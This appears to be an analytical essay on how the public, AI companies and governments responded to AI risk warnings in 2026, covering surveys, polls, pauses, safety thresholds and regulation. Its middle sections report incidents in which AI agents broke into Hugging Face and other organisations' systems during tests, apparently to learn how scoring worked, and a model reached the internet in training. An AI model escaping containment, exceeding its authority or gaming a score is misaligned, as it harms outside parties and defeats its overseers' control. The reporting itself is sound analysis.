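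None of these classes fits AI well enough to exclude the others. They lead to very different policies on slowing AI down, but differ much less on measuring it. Independent checks on how fast AI is speeding up its own development cost little compared with what the companies are spending. The checks would be worth having even if AI resembled electricity, and they would be far more valuable if it didn't. Naam wants better data because he doubts there will be an explosion, while Kapoor and colleagues want early warning in case their theory stops working.

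## How the public, AI companies and governments have responded to warnings about AI

Most people learn about the dangers of AI from the news, and few follow AI test scores. Researchers have therefore shown people different news stories and measured how their answers changed.

### Survey experiments

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI that threatened a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different date for each group. The fourth got no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a nearer date generally did not make people more worried about job losses. It also did not make them more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together,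 the three groups that read a forecast worried more than the fourth, but their views on policy were no different.

Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). That may be too harsh, because a short text about expert predictions is weak evidence. Of the dates given, only 2060 significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable. This would fit Noor and Yang's theory that a more surprising claim gives people more reason to doubt its source. But a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differed. With about 610 people in each, a gap of up to six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. People can also fear for their jobs and oppose a basic income for other reasons.

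Some critics of warnings about extinction worry that the warnings work too well and distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of their 10,800 participants, 9,300 were American and the rest British. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not tone.

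Reading the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause such harms 0.18 points higher. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower (out of ten), a borderline significant difference after the same adjustment. The third, larger experiment found no such drop.

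This is good evidence against the idea that one fear crowds out the other in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister with time to review only a few dangers a year could neglect biased software to focus on extinction risk, even if fear of extinction did not make voters any less concerned about bias.

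*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and extinction had the least. Campaigners might therefore do better to talk about jobs, though this doesn't make the risk to jobs a greater danger than extinction. A law that protects children from chatbots may also do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company.

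### What repeated polls show

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has tracked opinion by repeatedly asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives these percentages for the answer "more concerned".

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
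| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. The average then hardly changed for three years, while AI improved enormously. But opinion shifted within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These changes are lost in the average, which makes it look as if people reacted to one striking event and then stopped updating.

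Daily life with AI has so far been fairly safe for most people. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Someone who has used a chatbot for two years without trouble has learned something about chatbots, but almost nothing about what a more powerful system might do. Opinion did shift on jobs, with the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rising from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

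Political loyalty affects what people take from the same news. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A 19-point rise among liberals and almost no change among conservatives is unlikely to reflect the evidence alone, though groups that trust different sources can reasonably draw different conclusions from it.

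Pew's 2026 survey ended in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Later polls found widespread alarm, although the figure depends on the question. In mid-September, 63% of Americans told Politico's pollsters there was a real risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. In October, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results are closer than they seem, because Politico's 63% combines 26% who called the risk moderate with 37% who thought it significant or almost certain.

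In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. A politician might still see little to gain from acting on that preference. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes a separate poll in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither party. Voters rarely reward precautions, and those who distrust both parties equally won't reward either for taking them.

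### AI agents that reached outside systems

The alarm in September arose from an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out until four days later. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

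Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. AI agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal without authorisation, and Meta and Google disclosed cases of their own.

| Incident | Who knew, and when | What the company changed |
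|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Two-week pause in some training; largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Halt to external hacking tests; several weeks' pause in riskier training |
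| An OpenAI model gains internet access in training, 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the case within days | 11-day pause, then training cut off from the internet |

OpenAI responded much faster to the September incident than to the one in July, so it had evidently learned something about catching its own agents. But two months after discovering that its agents could get out of a test, it was still training a model in an environment with a gap in its containment.

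None of these incidents caused a disaster, but they are warning shots, limited harmful events that show a larger danger before it arrives. The size of that danger is a matter of judgement. The incidents are strong evidence that agents will sometimes exceed their authority and that developers can fail to notice, but weaker evidence that an AI system would try to take control of anything important, because most of the agents seem to have been using forbidden methods to get a good score.

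### Pauses, delays and new models

In August, OpenAI paused the part of its training that prepares models for release and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). After the September incident, it stopped training its most capable models altogether. It also postponed its sale of shares to the public and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

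OpenAI's pause in training was short. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared about three weeks later. In December, OpenAI agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses and said it had improved its safeguards.

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.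 Anthropic continued smaller experiments but held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safe, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial in that race, but small compared with how much the companies have sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at 1.9 times the old pace. At that rate, a company that did nothing for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in 87 weeks.

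Other decisions went the opposite way. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

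Investors did not slow down either. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its first public sale of shares, the largest on record. Early in the year, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. They made those plans before the summer's incidents, so the plans aren't evidence that investors ignored the incidents, but Amazon and Alphabet both raised their planned spending in July.

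The companies did change what they were doing, taking small, temporary steps to address the latest failure, but they carried on building more powerful systems. Whether that is complacent depends on how dangerous those systems are, which people disagree about.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can decide before a test what it will do if a model reaches a certain score, much as the school in Katja Grace's example has a rule for fires. Such thresholds should help people who update too slowly, because without them people can dismiss each small improvement as it comes.

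OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, define two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High in hacking for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and began releasing the model on 3 September.

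Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards for that level. It could argue that the August controls were those safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group gets the full abilities. A company without such a threshold might have released the whole model to the public, so the threshold did have an effect, but it set conditions for release more than it slowed development.

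OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the company had rated any model as Critical. A threshold based on what a model can do may miss dangers that come from how people set up a test or from hundreds of agents working together.

Anthropic's experience shows a different weakness of thresholds. Its old pledge to pause was also a threshold, and Anthropic withdrew it while competitors were catching up, when a pause would have hurt the company most. If whoever set a threshold can change it, the threshold still helps against forgetfulness and wishful thinking, because they have to change it openly and take the criticism. It helps much less against a strong incentive. Anthropic then delayed its next model in November even though no fixed rule required it to. Someone could take this as proof that rules are unnecessary, or that the company now decides for itself when to be careful.

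Uncertain measurements can also make a promise to stop hard to apply. Suppose a company had promised to stop when AI doubled the pace of its research. METR's estimate for Anthropic came close to that, but its range was so wide that the promise would not have settled whether to stop. A careful rule would have to state in advance what happens when the result is unclear, and whether the company or its critics bear the burden of proof.

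Amodei proposes a rule that needs less measurement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, though it exempts safety work. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A wait could matter if each model builds its successor in half the time the last one took. If the first takes 120 days, the next take 60, 30, 15 and so on, and any number of generations would fit into 240 days. With a 90-day wait before each model starts work, there would be at most about four generations a year, and people would have three months to study each one.

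Applying the rule still requires deciding which models advance the frontier and what counts as safety work, and for now Anthropic makes those decisions for itself.

### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a few days before the signing he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

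His main reason for opposing a slowdown was that China might gain an advantage (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country. If AI is as powerful as its developers expect, the first country to have it may gain a military advantage that is hard to reverse, and a country can't be sure that its rivals will stop when it does.

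Competition with China is a much weaker argument against smaller measures. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and audits and mandatory incident reports would use up much less. Stopping agents from breaking into other people's systems might even help American companies compete, since a company that can't control its own agents will probably struggle to keep spies out.

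Members of both parties in Congress proposed AI laws, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. Competition law was another obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down as collusion. Companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did may therefore need a government's permission to make such an agreement, as well as its help in checking that everyone keeps to it.

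Illinois adopted a law on auditing AI, which shows that individual states can go further than the federal government. A state law can apply to companies based elsewhere if they want to do business in the state. Critics reply that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow.

The European Union both tightened and loosened its rules. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine the developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that sorts job applications, some from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it wanted to cut the cost of compliance. Companies would indeed find it hard to comply without those standards,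 but the EU had known the original dates for two years.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The step is modest and commits neither country to slowing AI development. But if either government mistook an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, the two could do each other great harm, and a channel is an easy way to make this less likely.

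In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI for years, accused governments of a "dereliction of duty" for allowing private companies to gamble with everyone's lives. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Hardly any commercial benefit could justify letting companies decide whether to take a one-in-ten risk, but if the chance is one in a million, a long pause could do more harm than good, for example by delaying new medicines.

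Governments are easier to criticise for neglecting cheap precautions, as Britain's government did in February 2020. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would be worthwhile at almost any plausible level of danger, because without reports nobody can tell how great the danger is. By the end of July, American officials had been warned that AI agents might escape, but they could still reasonably say that nobody had proved a pause would make the world safer.

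### Whether it takes a warning shot

Many people who work on AI policy believe institutions ignore forecasts and respond only to warning shots. Much of what happened in 2026 seems to fit this view. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might get out of control, yet OpenAI paused its training only after its own agents did. The White House accord and the channel with China both came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face.

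The timing is limited evidence that the disclosures prompted these decisions. Companies disclosed incidents so often that every day between mid-July and early November fell within six weeks of a new disclosure. Any decision taken in those months would look like a response to one, including a decision that officials had been preparing since the spring. AI was also improving quickly and an election was approaching, so politicians had other reasons to take an interest in AI.

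There are also clear exceptions. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and long before an AI agent had attacked a company. OpenAI treated a model as High in February 2026 as a precaution. Amodei denies that any incident caused Anthropic's delay in November, although the events of that summer had already given him ample reason for one.

The incidents did not always produce action, either. Europe's postponement took effect two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Trump kept opposing restrictions through September, while OpenAI announced one problem after another. A warning shot will probably not persuade everybody, as predicted in the fire-alarm argument.

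The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that an organisation embarrassed by an incident responds quickly, and mainly to that kind of incident. For example, OpenAI cut its training off from the internet after a model reached the internet. Forecasts sometimes lead to broader rules, but slowly, which gives opponents years to weaken or postpone them.

Giving more weight to an incident than to a forecast is partly reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that companies cannot reliably contain their agents. Experts might be twice as likely to predict an escape if companies can't contain their agents than if they can, so a prediction would raise her estimate to 33%. An actual escape might be ten times as likely, so it would raise her estimate from 20% to 71%. Reacting more strongly to the escape is therefore reasonable, but she would be complacent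 if she had refused a cheap precaution that the warning already justified, or if the escape hardly changed her estimate.

People who wait for a warning shot also assume that one will come. The agents at Hugging Face left evidence and did limited damage, but the first serious failure of a more capable system may leave less evidence or do more damage.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study its risks, so governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late to prevent harm.

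The EU's law is an example of the first risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI and barely covered general-purpose models, so legislators had to add rules for them after ChatGPT was released. Starting early still helped, because they already had a draft law to amend, but anyone who had relied on the original version would have been watching for the wrong things.

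Whether a government should wait to regulate depends mostly on what it will learn in the meantime. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real and will eventually do 100 units of harm. A rule written now costs the equivalent of 10 units and has a 50% chance of preventing the harm. The expected total of the rule's cost and the remaining harm is 25 units. If the government instead waits a year and the danger is real, there is a 40% chance that the harm occurs during that year.

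If the government spends the year on research that shows whether the danger is real and how to prevent it, the expected total falls to about 14, and waiting is clearly better. If it learns nothing, it faces the same choice a year later and the total rises to about 30. These numbers are invented to illustrate how two people who both say "we need more evidence" can mean very different things, since one may be paying for tests and inspections while the other is just waiting.

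In this example, waiting also stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm during the year passes about 80%, even if the research is perfect. Rapid improvement in a technology makes delay more dangerous and can make last year's research less useful, as happened with the trial of AI help for novices in biology.

Some measures avoid much of the dilemma. A government can require companies to report incidents, give inspectors access, and pass rules that expire unless legislators renew them. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing and evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies. Such measures would make waiting more useful, though they would not make a dangerous model safe by themselves. A government could also decide early what to require but impose most of the burden later, by passing a rule that takes effect only if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Such a rule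 would have the same problems as the companies' own thresholds.

### Whether companies gain from warning

Many people suspect that AI companies advertise danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Warnings can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised this objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for the leading companies would let them "close the club behind them", and that Amodei had not explained how to keep the regulators honest.

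Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would spare most small firms, including those that use such models but don't build them. They would burden a newcomer trying to build one, so Le Pogam is right that they could protect the leading companies. But almost any safety rule could do the same in an industry with high costs, such as aviation.

Tech Trenches raises the more practical objection that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only the company knew when pretraining was supposed to start, and only the company will decide when it is safe to begin. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October, as a risk to investors, in the document it filed before selling shares. A month later, an essay presented the delay as an example of responsibility.

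That earlier disclosure makes the delay easier to believe, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement in such a document can have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the essay came out, which doesn't look like how investors would react to a painful sacrifice. But funds that track a share index had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

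The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is very dangerous, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to adopt good practices but also to build superintelligence faster. If he is right, Anthropic's presence in the race could make matters worse even if its warnings are sincere.

If a company would warn of danger 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the warning has a diagnosticity (the ratio of those two rates) of only 1.5. Actions against the company's own interests are more informative. OpenAI gave up a release and postponed a sale of shares. Its admission that its agents had broken into another company brought investigations as well as attention, so it is hard to see the admission as good advertising. Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack first, had nothing to gain from making OpenAI's models sound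 impressive.

Scepticism about AI companies is a good reason to want somebody else to do the checking, though it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. An independent evaluator inside Anthropic could tell the public which day in January pretraining began and whether the security work was finished by then.
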